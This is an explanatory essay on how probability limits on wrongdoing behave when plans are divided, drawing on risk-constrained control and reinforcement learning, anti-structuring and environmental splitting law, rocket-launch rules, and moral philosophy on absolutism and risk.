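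A guarantee made at the start can still be useful. Wang and Gros interpret theirs as applying over many missions, so a company with a large fleet could use it to keep its long-run losses to 1% of voyages. But a moral limit is supposed to guide the agent during the storm, and here Fiacchini and colleagues seem to be right. Their remedy is harder to apply to a moral limit, because there is no slightly larger region in which killing an innocent person counts as safe. An absolutist would have to relax the probability limit instead, for instance by allowing the least risky option when no option meets the limit.

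### Keeping a price instead of a limit

An agent can also be time-consistent by carrying a penalty for violations from one decision to the next. This method comes from *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). Their program applies a penalty for each step the system spends in a forbidden state. It finds the best policy for that penalty, working backwards from the last step, and calculates an upper bound on the policy's risk. It then adjusts the penalty and repeats until the bound is just within the limit, which usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

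They tested it on a simulated Mars landing, using real terrain. The spacecraft could correct its landing point three times, by up to 3 kilometres, then 20 metres, then 6 metres, and each correction had a random error. The program minimised how far a rover would have to drive after landing to reach its scientific targets.

| Limit on the chance of a failed landing | Penalty for a failed landing | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
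| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 725 m | 0.99% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter added less than 8 metres to the drive. With the 0.1% limit, the program left most of the allowed risk unused because the best landing site jumped from one target to another as the penalty rose, and no penalty gave a risk close to 0.1%.

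Under the 1% limit, the spacecraft chooses as if a failed landing were only as bad as 725 metres of driving. Once the program has found this penalty, the spacecraft no longer needs the limit. It can apply the same penalty to the remaining risks at each later stage, and it will make the choices in the original policy. The penalty doesn't change with the weather, so the spacecraft has no reason to abandon its plan.

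This result is awkward for an absolutist because the agent now weighs violations against other goods in every decision, as Huemer proposed. The penalty for violations also keeps the risk within the limit only in the situation for which the program calculated it. If the terrain is rockier than the map showed, the risk may be much higher under the same penalty.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) avoids the union bound by having the agent track whether a violation has already happened. In one simulation of managing a fishery over 100 periods, the stock had to have at least a 75% chance of never falling below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovers. The paper's method produced an average catch of 130.1 units, compared with 121.7 for a method that applies a penalty in every period of violation.

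The two methods also behave differently after a violation. Once the stock has fallen below 13 units, the policy of Schmid and colleagues catches all the remaining fish, because further overfishing can't add to the chance of a *first* violation. The policy with repeated penalties fishes more cautiously for most of the period, then crashes the stock near the end, when few penalties remain. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that such policies may be controversial. In a court, for example, a judge following theirs would stop caring about the risk of further wrongful convictions after discovering one.

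The best policy under a limit on total risk can include a lottery. Suppose the limit is 1%, one plan has a 0.5% risk, and another, much more useful, has a 2% risk. If the agent draws lots before it starts and picks the riskier plan one time in three, its total risk is exactly 1%. But if it draws the riskier plan, it then has to carry out a plan that it could not have chosen directly under the limit.

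### An agent with no last step

So far, each mission has had an end. If an agent runs indefinitely with the same independent risk of a violation at every step, its chance of having avoided any violation falls towards zero, however small the risk. Schmid and colleagues note that a system's chance of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions, and that this is why limits on single steps are especially popular for endless tasks.

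To have any chance of never committing a violation, the agent has to make its risks shrink, and they must shrink fast enough. If the risks at successive steps are r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on, all below 1 and independent, the chance of never having a violation is

(1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3)…

This product is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite number.

| Risk allowed at step k | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Chance of a violation in an endless run, if the agent uses every allowance |
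| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 1% / k | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| 1% / (k × (k + 1)) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1 million | Less than 1% |
| 1% / 2^k | 1 in 200 | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 10^32 | Less than 1% |

With the allowances in the second row, a violation becomes more likely than not only after about 10^30 steps, and no real agent would last long enough for that to matter. For a real agent, the total risk over a long but finite life is usually more useful to know.

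The last two rows keep the total below 1%, but they allow the agent almost no risk in later steps. Slovic and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on an ordinary car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million. If each step is one trip, an agent whose limit halves every time cannot take the 16th trip. With the slower schedule in the third row, it cannot take the 187th. By then it is not allowed to drive even to take someone to hospital, although the trip is no more dangerous than the first one.

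A running account of risk is more flexible than a fixed schedule because the agent can save its risk budget for emergencies. But the agent can't keep taking risks of any fixed size forever, so it eventually has to refuse a risk of a size it once accepted.

Designers can avoid this by giving less weight to the distant future. Fiacchini and colleagues mention earlier work that limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities over an endless run. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a constant risk of 0.01% per step has a discounted total of 1%. The agent can then continue indefinitely without its allowance shrinking. But if the risks are independent, a violation becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 steps and is eventually certain.

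### Limits for AI agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error, often make the remaining budget part of what the agent observes. In the influential *Saute RL* (2022), the agent starts with a safety budget, subtracts an amount for each unsafe event, and tries to keep the balance at or above zero in every run, not just on average. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists many related methods, including some for probability limits and some for games with several agents.

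These budgets don't necessarily prevent splitting, because many of them count harm that has happened, not risks the agent has taken. If an agent takes a 0.9% risk of a violation and no violation occurs, its budget is unchanged, so it can take the same risk again. A designer could instead subtract the estimated probability of a violation from the budget at each step. If the estimates were never too low and the agent never exceeded the budget, the union bound would keep the total risk within it.

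Discounting can also refill the account. In *Saute RL*, if z is the budget before a step, l is the cost of the step and γ is the discount factor, the budget after the step is

(z − l) / γ.

After each step, *Beyond Hard Constraints* divides the remaining budget by the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, the budget grows by about 1% after any step in which the agent spends nothing, so the agent can spend 1% of its budget at every step forever without the budget shrinking. This makes sense if later harm matters less, but being killed at the agent's thousandth step is as bad for a person as being killed at its first.

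A designer also has to decide when a run ends. Training usually consists of separate episodes that each start with the full risk budget. If an agent in use treats every task as a new episode with a 1% budget, its total risk over 1,000 independent tasks can reach 99.996%. The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which limits risk over a whole run, would have the same weakness if the agent's employer divided its work into many short runs.

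An AI agent may also not know the true probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows how to put an upper bound on the risk of an action anyway. Its oracle assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates them as evidence comes in. The true theory is unknown, but with a chance of at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δ times its starting value.

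For example, suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 10%, and δ is 1%. Then there is at least a 99% chance that its probability never falls below 0.1%. A cautious filter could use the highest risk of harm that any theory with a probability of at least 0.09% assigns to the proposed action. If the true theory is among these theories, the action's real risk is at most that figure. The filter allows the action if the figure is below 1%.

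The 99% guarantee is that the risk estimates are not too low at any step. The agent can still cause harm over its whole run. If it takes 100 independent actions and each has a real risk of 1%, it will probably cause harm at least once, even if every estimate is correct. Used this way, the filter limits the risk of each action separately, with a careful method for estimating p.

The result is still useful for building a stricter rule. Since the estimates all hold at once with at least 99% probability, a designer could add them up as the agent acts and stop it when the sum reaches 1%. The total chance of harm would then be at most 2%, with 1% for the possibility that the estimates fail and 1% for the risks the agent takes. However, the sum would grow quickly, because the filter estimates each action's risk using the most pessimistic theory it still includes. If that theory always overestimated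 the risk tenfold, and the evidence didn't rule it out, the agent would have to stop after a tenth of the actions it could safely have taken.

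## How do laws deal with acts divided to stay under a limit?

Lawmakers have dealt with splitting for decades, usually where the limit is an amount of money or an area of land, not a probability. Some laws apply the limit to the total of a person's acts within a period. Others forbid dividing an act to stay under the limit, or require officials to assess a whole project however its developers have divided it.

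### Adding up a day's cash

US banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. Larger transactions are legal, but some customers want to avoid a report because it may interest the tax authorities. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day.

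If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank has to report $11,000, because it must count all its domestic branches together. Sending a friend with the second deposit makes no difference if the bank knows whose money it is. Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so the customer doesn't get a separate limit for each day of a weekend. But the bank adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, so depositing $6,000 and withdrawing $5,000 doesn't trigger a report.

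The bank therefore has to know who is behind each transaction, but not why the customer made two deposits instead of one. The weakness is that the total resets to zero each business day, like the renewed risk budgets of some controllers. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of 250 business days deposits $2.25 million without passing the limit. A customer can also stay under the limit by using two banks on the same day, since neither bank has to count the other's deposits.

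According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer. A higher threshold would let people move more cash each day without a report, but it wouldn't stop them from spreading a large sum over several days.

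### Forbidding division for the purpose of evasion

Congress created the offence of structuring in 1986 to stop people from dividing transactions to avoid bank reports. The current text, in govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure a transaction, or to try or help to do so, "for the purpose of evading" a report. The law doesn't require the transactions to fall within a set period or take place at the same bank. A 1986 Senate report gives the example of someone who exchanges $18,000 in cash for two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a report.

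Prosecutors have to prove that a person divided the deposits in order to stay under the limit. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and banks it every evening commits no crime, even if her bank records look exactly like those of someone depositing a large sum of cash in pieces.

The judges in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) disagreed about what else prosecutors had to prove. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought checks for $9,500 each. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one check each, but cancelled when they heard that the bank would have to report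 the purchases. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had divided the money to avoid the reports, but said he didn't know this was illegal. At the time, a separate section of the law set the punishment, and it covered only people "willfully violating" the ban. Five of the nine judges agreed with Ratzlaf that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was unlawful. They reasoned that the word "willfully" would add nothing if intending to avoid the reports were enough for a conviction.

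The majority also denied that dividing a transaction is obviously wrong. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit, and someone else might make small deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars. In 1873 the same court had accepted that a person could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more. People used to give $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the yearly limit on untaxed gifts.

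The four dissenting judges answered that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. They didn't think someone who divides cash to avoid a report could complain of having no warning, because that person already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the ruling forced the government to drop many pending cases because investigators had gathered no evidence that the defendants knew structuring was a crime. In September 1994, within nine months of the ruling, Congress sided with the dissenters and removed the willfulness requirement from structuring prosecutions. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. It rises to ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity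 involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, so the law uses a running total to set the punishment but not to define the offence.

A similar rule about risk would forbid an agent to divide a plan to avoid exceeding the limit t. It would apply to the thief who loosens a large bolt over two days to keep each day's added risk low, and to someone who wires up 1,000 separate switches so that pressing a forbidden master button becomes permissible, which Tarsney's Minimalism seems to allow. It wouldn't apply to the judge who convicts 100 defendants as their cases arrive, or to an agent that does the most beneficial act allowed each day and never adds up the risks. Neither is trying to evade the limit, although they may create just as much risk as someone who is.

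### Judging the whole project

European environmental law deals with divided projects regardless of why they were divided. Since the 1980s, a directive has required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before permitting them. For many types of project, governments can set size thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. Developers can try to stay under a threshold by "salami-slicing", which *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) defines as splitting a larger project into smaller units before or during the assessment procedure.

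The leading case is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Ireland required an assessment for new forests of more than 70 hectares, land reclamation above 100 hectares and peat extraction above 50. The forestry rule also counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, so one developer couldn't avoid an assessment by planting 60 adjacent hectares each year. But several developers could each stay under 70 hectares and together cover a whole nature area.

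Land reclamation had no such protection. In the Burren, a limestone region known for its plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites, which averaged about four hectares each and covered 256 hectares in total. None of the clearance had led to an assessment. Peat extraction at one bog began in 1994 on an area below the threshold, and had passed 50 hectares by the time someone asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment.

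Ireland replied that the cleared land was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, and that nobody had proved developers were abusing the thresholds. The CJEU held that proof of abuse was unnecessary, because the fault lay in how Ireland had written its rules. A government that sets a size threshold must make sure that splitting projects doesn't defeat the purpose of the law. Otherwise every project of a certain type could escape assessment, even if together they had significant effects.

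That reasoning applies to farmers who each clear four hectares without knowing about one another. The Irish authorities would need to know what other people nearby were doing, but not what any of them intended.

### What counts as one project?

The EU Court of Justice has no single test for when separate steps count as one project. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), the European Commission's digest of the case law, describes a dispute about two Belgian nuclear plants, Doel 1 and Doel 2. A Belgian law allowed one to restart and postponed the closure of the other, in both cases for about ten years. The plants needed €700 million of upgrades to keep running. The court found that the law and the building work were "inextricably linked" and formed a single project, although one of the plants still needed a further permit.

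When officials approve a project in stages, they normally have to assess the effects of the whole project before the main decision. They can leave an effect until a later stage only if they can't identify it sooner. This prevents a developer from getting the whole project approved and having its damage examined piece by piece afterwards.

A project also has to involve physical work. In a case about Brussels airport, the court held that renewing an operating permit wasn't a project if nothing on the site would change. But if earlier works at the airport had needed an assessment but hadn't had one, the national court had to make sure that one was done by the time the permit was renewed. An authority may therefore have to revisit past steps when it decides on a later one.

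Separate projects can also count, so it matters less how a project's boundaries are drawn. Covington's *EU Court of Justice clarifies that the exploratory drilling of petroleum* (2015), a law firm's commentary, describes a ruling on test drilling. When officials decide whether the drilling needs an assessment, they must consider any other project in the area that would increase the drilling's environmental effects, including projects of a different kind.

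In a later case, a company could lawfully divide a project to stay under a size limit, but not to avoid an environmental assessment. In 2013, according to the European Ombudsman's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-110/20*, an Australian company called Global Petroleum applied for four permits to explore for oil and gas in neighbouring parts of the Adriatic. Italian law capped each permit at 750 square kilometres, and each application was for slightly less, so together they covered almost 3,000 square kilometres. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-110/20 Regione Puglia* (2022) allowed a government to grant several such permits to one company, provided that other companies had fair access and that the authorities assessed the combined environmental effects.

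| Rule | What someone has to know about the agent | How a divided plan can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-day aggregation | Who is behind each transaction | Use several days or several banks |
| Structuring offence | Why the agent divided the transaction | Divide it for some other reason |
| Environmental assessment | Which works belong together, and what else is happening nearby | Continue an existing activity without new works |

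### From amounts to probabilities

These three limits are set in dollars, hectares and square kilometres, which are easier to add up than probabilities. Two deposits of $9,000 always come to $18,000, but the total risk of two acts also depends on how their risks are related. An official could use the union bound instead, but would still need a good estimate of each risk.

A ban on purposeful splitting is the easiest of these legal rules to apply to a probability limit, because nobody has to calculate the plan's exact total risk. An agent breaks the ban if it expected the undivided plan to exceed the limit and divided it for that reason.

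The legal practice of counting other people's acts is harder to apply to moral limits. A project that goes over an environmental threshold has to be assessed, but a government can still approve it even if it will do damage. Including the neighbours' projects therefore delays the developer and adds expense, but doesn't by itself rule the project out. If a moral limit forbids every act once the total is too high, counting everyone's acts together soon leaves nobody permitted to act, as Huemer showed with juries.

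### A limit on risk for each rocket launch

The United States limits risk directly when it licenses rocket launches. Under Federal Aviation Administration rules that took effect in 2021, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the general public can be at most 1 in 10,000 for each launch. The risk to any one member of the public can be at most 1 in a million, and people in aircraft have separate protection.

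A limit on expected casualties also limits the chance of hurting anyone, since any accident that hurts someone causes at least one casualty. It requires a lower probability for accidents that would hurt more people. If the only danger were an accident that would injure 100 people, its probability could be at most 1 in a million.

Until 2016, the agency set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects, each 30 expected casualties per million launches. It then replaced these with one limit of 100 per million for all three hazards combined, which an operator can divide among them. But the same reform separated launch from reentry, so a spacecraft that goes up and comes back can use the full limit twice, for a total of 200 expected casualties per million missions.

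The licensing rules set no yearly total. If operators made 200 launches a year, each at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. With 10,000 launches a year, the expected number would be one a year, although each launch would be as safe as before. The Range Commanders Council, which publishes shared safety standards for US test ranges, has recommended a yearly ceiling as well, but its standards are guidance for the ranges, not a condition of the agency's licences.

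An operator can also benefit from dividing a cargo. Suppose one large rocket would cause an expected 1.5 casualties per 10,000 launches, which is over the limit, while two smaller rockets would each cause 0.9, which is under it. The operator is allowed to launch the two smaller rockets, even though together they pose more risk to the public than the large one.

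## Which rules give the same answer however the plan is divided?

The rocket operator gains by dividing a cargo only because the limit applies to each launch separately. If the regulator replaced the limit with a charge of $10 million per expected casualty, the operator would owe $1,500 for launching the large rocket and $1,800 for launching the two smaller ones ($900 each), so dividing the cargo would no longer help.

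### A price on each risk

Huemer's proposal to give a violation a finite weight W, and so count a risk p of one as p × W, is a moral version of this charge. Convicting a defendant who has a 0.9% chance of being innocent costs 0.009W. A hundred such convictions cost

0.009W + 0.009W + … + 0.009W = 0.9W,

and the total is the same if the judge signs all 100 with one stroke of the pen. It is also the same for the informant's defendants, the prisoners in the yard and 100 unrelated cases, because expected numbers add up however the events are related.

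Learning as the plan goes along doesn't change its expected harm either. In the yard, where one of 111 prisoners is innocent, the expected harm of the 13th conviction is W/111 at the start and rises to W/99 if the first 12 prisoners turn out to be guilty. But there is only a 99/111 chance that all 12 are guilty, and if one of them is innocent, the 13th conviction does no harm. The average is 99/111 × W/99 = W/111.

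As long as the benefits of the convictions also add up, the best plan therefore contains exactly those convictions that do more good than harm. The judge can choose them one at a time, without looking at the whole plan.

This works only if every violation counts. It fails if W is a single penalty for committing one or more violations, because the second and third then add nothing.

| Cost of 100 convictions at 0.9% each | Violations always occur together | Independent | Violations exclude one another |
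| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every violation counts | 0.9W | 0.9W | 0.9W |
| Only the first counts | 0.009W | 0.595W | 0.9W |

When the cases are independent, division matters again, but an agent would get around this rule by merging its acts, whereas it would get around a per-action limit by splitting them. Suppose each conviction does 0.007W of good. The rule counts 0.009W of harm for a single conviction, so the judge should acquit. For all 100 together, it counts only 0.595W of harm against 0.7W of good, so he should convict everyone. Any batch of 60 or more passes. The rule is hard to defend because it counts no extra harm for a second innocent person in prison, who has as much to complain about as the first.

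### What a price gives up

A finite W means that enough good can justify a certain violation. If W equals the value of 1,000 lives, a government may execute a man it knows to be innocent to save 1,001 people, which is the kind of reasoning Anscombe rejected. Convicting 111 defendants who each have a 0.9% chance of being innocent also counts as almost exactly as bad as framing one man who is certainly innocent, although the two acts are very different.

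Raising W makes both deliberate violations and ordinary risks harder to justify. If W were worth a million lives, a car trip with a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing someone would have to do more good than saving a quarter of a life. A defender could give accidents a lower weight than deliberate punishment, but the weight on deliberate punishment would still be finite.

Tenenbaum objects to the multiplication itself. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But a person who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to minimise the amount of disrespect in the world, and it is far from clear that a 10% chance of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie. Tenenbaum argues that even if people who always multiply do best in the long run, this means at most that they will commit fewer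 or less serious violations, which isn't the aim of a strict duty.

Tenenbaum thinks that killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and that probability alone doesn't separate them. A bad driver who is an even worse shot may be more likely to kill someone by giving him a lift than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering him. A defender of a per-action limit can't use this objection against Huemer, because Tenenbaum considers probability thresholds to be versions of the same mistake.

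### Filtering first and weighing afterwards

Barrington's Filtered Maximization first applies a limit, discarding the acts that fall too far short of the agent's duties, and then weighs up the rest. In Barrington's example, killing one person has a "duty value" of −10 million and breaking a promise has one of −10,000. The agent multiplies these values by their probabilities, adds them up, and discards any act whose total is below −1,000.

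This filter sets a lower probability limit for acts that might kill more people. An act may have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person but only a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two. In effect, the filter limits expected killings to 0.0001 per act, much as the launch rules limit expected casualties.

It has the same weakness as the launch rules. If each of 20,000 acts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a different person, every act would pass, because an act exactly at the cut-off is allowed. Barrington's numbers imply two expected deaths for the series and, if the risks are independent, an 86.5% chance of at least one. If the series were counted as a single act, its duty value would be −20 million, which is 20,000 times the allowance.

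The weighing stage doesn't prevent this. It requires each act to do more than 1,000 units of good, and in one of Barrington's examples a unit is worth a dollar. An agent could therefore accept two expected deaths for a little over $20 million, as long as the money came in 20,000 instalments, even though the same agent would refuse any sum to kill one person for certain.

Applying the filter to the whole series would make it a whole-course limit, with the same difficulties. It would still be easier to implement than a limit on the chance of *any* violation, because expected killings add up exactly, whether or not the risks are related. An agent that had used a tenth of its allowance would have nine tenths left.

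Barrington also shows that a lottery can get a forbidden act through the filter. Someone points a gun at a woman called Amber, with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger has a small chance of preventing many deaths, but the 99% chance of killing Amber rules it out. Suppose instead that the agent tosses 14 coins, and a machine pulls the trigger only if they all come up heads. The risk to Amber falls to about 1 in 16,500, which is low enough to pass. Barrington finds this hard to justify and doubts that any absolutist who accepts small risks can avoid it. If the agent ran the machine again every day, Amber would be more likely dead than alive after about 11,500 runs.

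The coins make no difference under a rule that weighs expected harm against expected good, because they divide both by 16,384. The lottery is therefore worth running only if pulling the trigger outright would be.

### Why limits and division don't mix

Barrington traces some of this behaviour to a principle of decision theory called independence. Under this principle, possible results that two options share shouldn't affect which option is better. Filtered Maximization violates the principle, and so does any limit on total probability.

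Suppose a commander has a 5% limit on the chance of killing a civilian. His only way ashore carries a 2% risk. Once ashore, he can take an enemy position on foot and lose many soldiers, or shell it, which carries a 4.1% risk. If he chooses before landing, the limit forbids shelling because the total risk would be about 6%. If he lands without killing anyone and then chooses, the limit allows shelling because only the 4.1% risk remains. If he instead uses a penalty of W times the probability of killing a civilian, the landing adds 0.02W to both plans and cancels out, so he gets the same answer before and after landing.

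The numbers follow an abstract case by Barrington, who isn't troubled by the result. If a prohibition applies with full force only above a certain level of risk, a shared risk can matter because it may take the total over that level. That seems right as a description of absolutism, but it also means the commander can change the verdict by putting off the decision.

An absolutist could keep independence and give up continuity instead. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, continuity implies that a small enough chance of a terrible result is always worth taking for some better prospect. Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that without continuity, the remaining principles allow an agent to rank options first by one kind of value and use a second kind only to break ties. Dividing a plan doesn't affect that ranking. But an agent who ranks options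 first by their risk of a violation would refuse any added risk, however small, and so end up like the person huddled in the corner.

### Letting ordinary goods run out

Another approach keeps both principles and changes the values. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) uses orthodox expected utility theory to defend the claim that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. In Barrington's account, a violation might count for −10 million, while all other goods together can never be worth more than 1,000. Each extra good then adds less than the one before. The agent only maximises expected value, but no quantity of goods can outweigh a chance of violation above 1 in 10,000.

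The implications of this for a long series depend on whether the agent remembers the good it has already done. Suppose it can repeat an act that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, where a death counts as a loss of 100 units, and each repetition raises the good done so far halfway to the ceiling of 1,000.

| Repetition | Good added if earlier good counts | Good added if the agent starts afresh | Cost of the risk |
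| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 2nd | 250 | 500 | 100 |
| 3rd | 125 | 500 | 100 |
| 4th | 62.5 | 500 | 100 |

An agent that adds up the risk from its past acts stops after the third act. An agent that judges each act separately never stops, and after 100,000 acts it will have killed one person on average.

Because the first agent's values are bounded, its total risk is limited even though no rule sets a limit for the whole course of action. This would hold with other numbers too. The agent accepts a risk only when the good added outweighs the expected harm, and the total good it ever adds is less than 1,000. The total expected harm it accepts must therefore also be less than 1,000, which keeps its expected number of killings below 1 in 10,000 over its whole life.

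A ceiling also raises the question of whose acts count in a new form. If the ceiling covers all the good in the world, what other people have already achieved takes up most of it, and almost no risk is worth taking. If it covers only the agent's own good deeds, two agents may have to treat the same risk differently because one has done more good in the past.

Barrington's main objection concerns duties that rank below the prohibition on killing but above ordinary goods. Gary runs a charity and is going to work to approve a plan that will save 5 million lives. He can drive his usual car, or spend an extra dollar to take one that removes carbon from the air and saves one more life. Suppose the first life saved is worth a million units and all lives saved together can be worth at most 5 million. The remaining lives must then be worth less than 0.8 units each on average, and the last one even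 less. This implies that the extra life is worth less than the dollar and Gary should keep his money, which can't be right.

Smith makes a related objection. If the first person's headache counts for 1, the second's for a half and the third's for a quarter, people's pain matters less simply because others are also in pain.

### Dividing the outcomes instead of the acts

Some absolutists apply a probability cut-off to each possible outcome. The agent ignores every outcome whose own probability is below the cut-off. If any remaining outcome includes a violation, no ordinary good can outweigh it. Barrington shows that this rule and a per-action limit can give different answers, although they look much alike.

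Boris and Doris are commanders who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building full of civilians. If they malfunctioned, Boris's would hit a building with 100 people inside, and Doris's would hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 people and are equally likely to be hit. The probability cut-off is 0.3%.

| Commander | Outcomes in which civilians die | Verdict |
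| --- | --- | --- |
| Boris | 100 deaths (0.4%) | Forbidden |
| Doris | 99 deaths (0.2%) or 101 deaths (0.2%) | Allowed |

Both tests have the same chance of killing civilians and the same expected number of deaths. A per-action limit forbids both because it compares the total chance of a violation with t. Filtered Maximization also forbids both. Ignoring improbable outcomes allows Doris to go ahead because her possible victims are in two buildings. With enough buildings, this rule would allow even a missile with a 99% chance of killing civilians. If the missile were equally likely to hit any of 400 buildings, the chance of killing civilians in each one would be just under 0.25%.

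Barrington uses a third commander, Morris, to argue against lowering the cut-off whenever there are more outcomes to consider. Morris's missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he may test it. Someone then offers him one of 400 different prizes, chosen at random, if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.25%, so the rule excludes all of them along with the malfunction, leaving no outcomes to assess. Lowering the cut-off enough to include the prizes also includes the malfunction, which is slightly more likely than any single prize. The test is then forbidden, even though the offer only made it more attractive.

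Smith discusses a repair proposed by Lee-Stronach, under which an agent ignores an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the act's most likely outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to assess, but dividing outcomes can still change the verdict. In Barrington's example, an act has a 99.8% chance of being safe and a 0.2% chance of a violation, and the agent ignores any outcome less than 0.3% as likely as the most likely one. The violation is about 0.2% as likely as the safe outcome, so the agent ignores it. If we divide the safe outcome into two outcomes of 49.9% each, the violation is about 0.4% as likely as either, so it counts and the act is forbidden.

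### The lottery paradox

These troubles resemble the lottery paradox, a puzzle about belief that philosophers usually credit to Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. If a high enough probability entitles us to believe something, we may believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which we know is false.

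In Smith's version, someone can relieve a friend's headache by handing over a pill from a pile of 10 million. One pill is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If the person may ignore chances below 1 in 5 million, they may ignore the 1 in 10 million chance of poisoning the friend. With ten poisoned pills, the chance is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the chance of handing over any particular pill, poisoned or not, is still only 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignored all these outcomes would be treating it as impossible to hand over any pill at all.

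Applying a probability cut-off to each step can give a different answer from applying it to the whole plan, because the probability of "A or B" can be higher than that of either A or B alone. A and B can each fall below the cut-off when "A or B" does not.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith therefore proposes a different test. An agent may ignore a possible outcome if it would be *abnormal*, meaning that it would call for a special explanation if it happened. Suppose a sober driver takes a well-maintained car on a short trip to buy painkillers. If someone died in an accident, the accident would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. If the agent instead hands over a random pill and it is poisoned, no special explanation is needed, because the agent was as likely to pick that pill as any other in the pile.

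Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal ones. The degree for "A or B" is

abnormality(A or B) = the smaller of abnormality(A) and abnormality(B).

To explain why "A or B" happened, it is enough to explain one of them, so "A or B" needs only as much explanation as the easier of the two. If A and B are each abnormal enough to ignore, then "A or B" is also abnormal enough to ignore. This means that if an outcome is too normal to ignore, at least one of its parts is as well, however the outcome is divided.

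Someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward might have an 80% chance of catching the disease. Divided equally among the hour's 3,600 seconds, that is about a 1 in 4,500 chance per second. Under Smith's rule, the visitor can't ignore the risk in any of those seconds, however small it is, because catching the disease then would need no special explanation.

The answer can still change when the same outcome could come about in both normal and abnormal ways. For example, a friend might die because the agent picked a poisoned pill or because a factory had mislabelled the painkillers. Dividing the death into these two outcomes might let the agent ignore the second. Smith proves that further division eventually stops changing the answer, once the ways each outcome could come about are all equally abnormal.

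Smith applies the test to the outcomes of one act, but the formula extends to a series. Suppose the judge convicts 100 defendants, each on the word of several reliable witnesses. If any defendant were innocent, something would have to explain how the witnesses had gone wrong. Each wrongful conviction would therefore be abnormal, and by the formula "at least one wrongful conviction" would be abnormal too. The judge may ignore the risk whether he considers the cases separately or together. In the prison yard, by contrast, nothing special has to explain why a particular prisoner was the one who stood aside, so the judge can't ignore the risk for a single prisoner or for all of them together.

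The rule gives the same answer at both scales, but in the witness cases it lets the judge ignore a large total risk. If each of those defendants has an independent 0.9% chance of being innocent, the judge may ignore a 59.5% chance of at least one wrongful conviction, or a 99% chance if there are 510 defendants. Smith concedes that a highly probable outcome can count as abnormal and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter standard of abnormality when the stakes are high, and adds that people who may ignore a risk don't have to, but neither reply limits the total risk.

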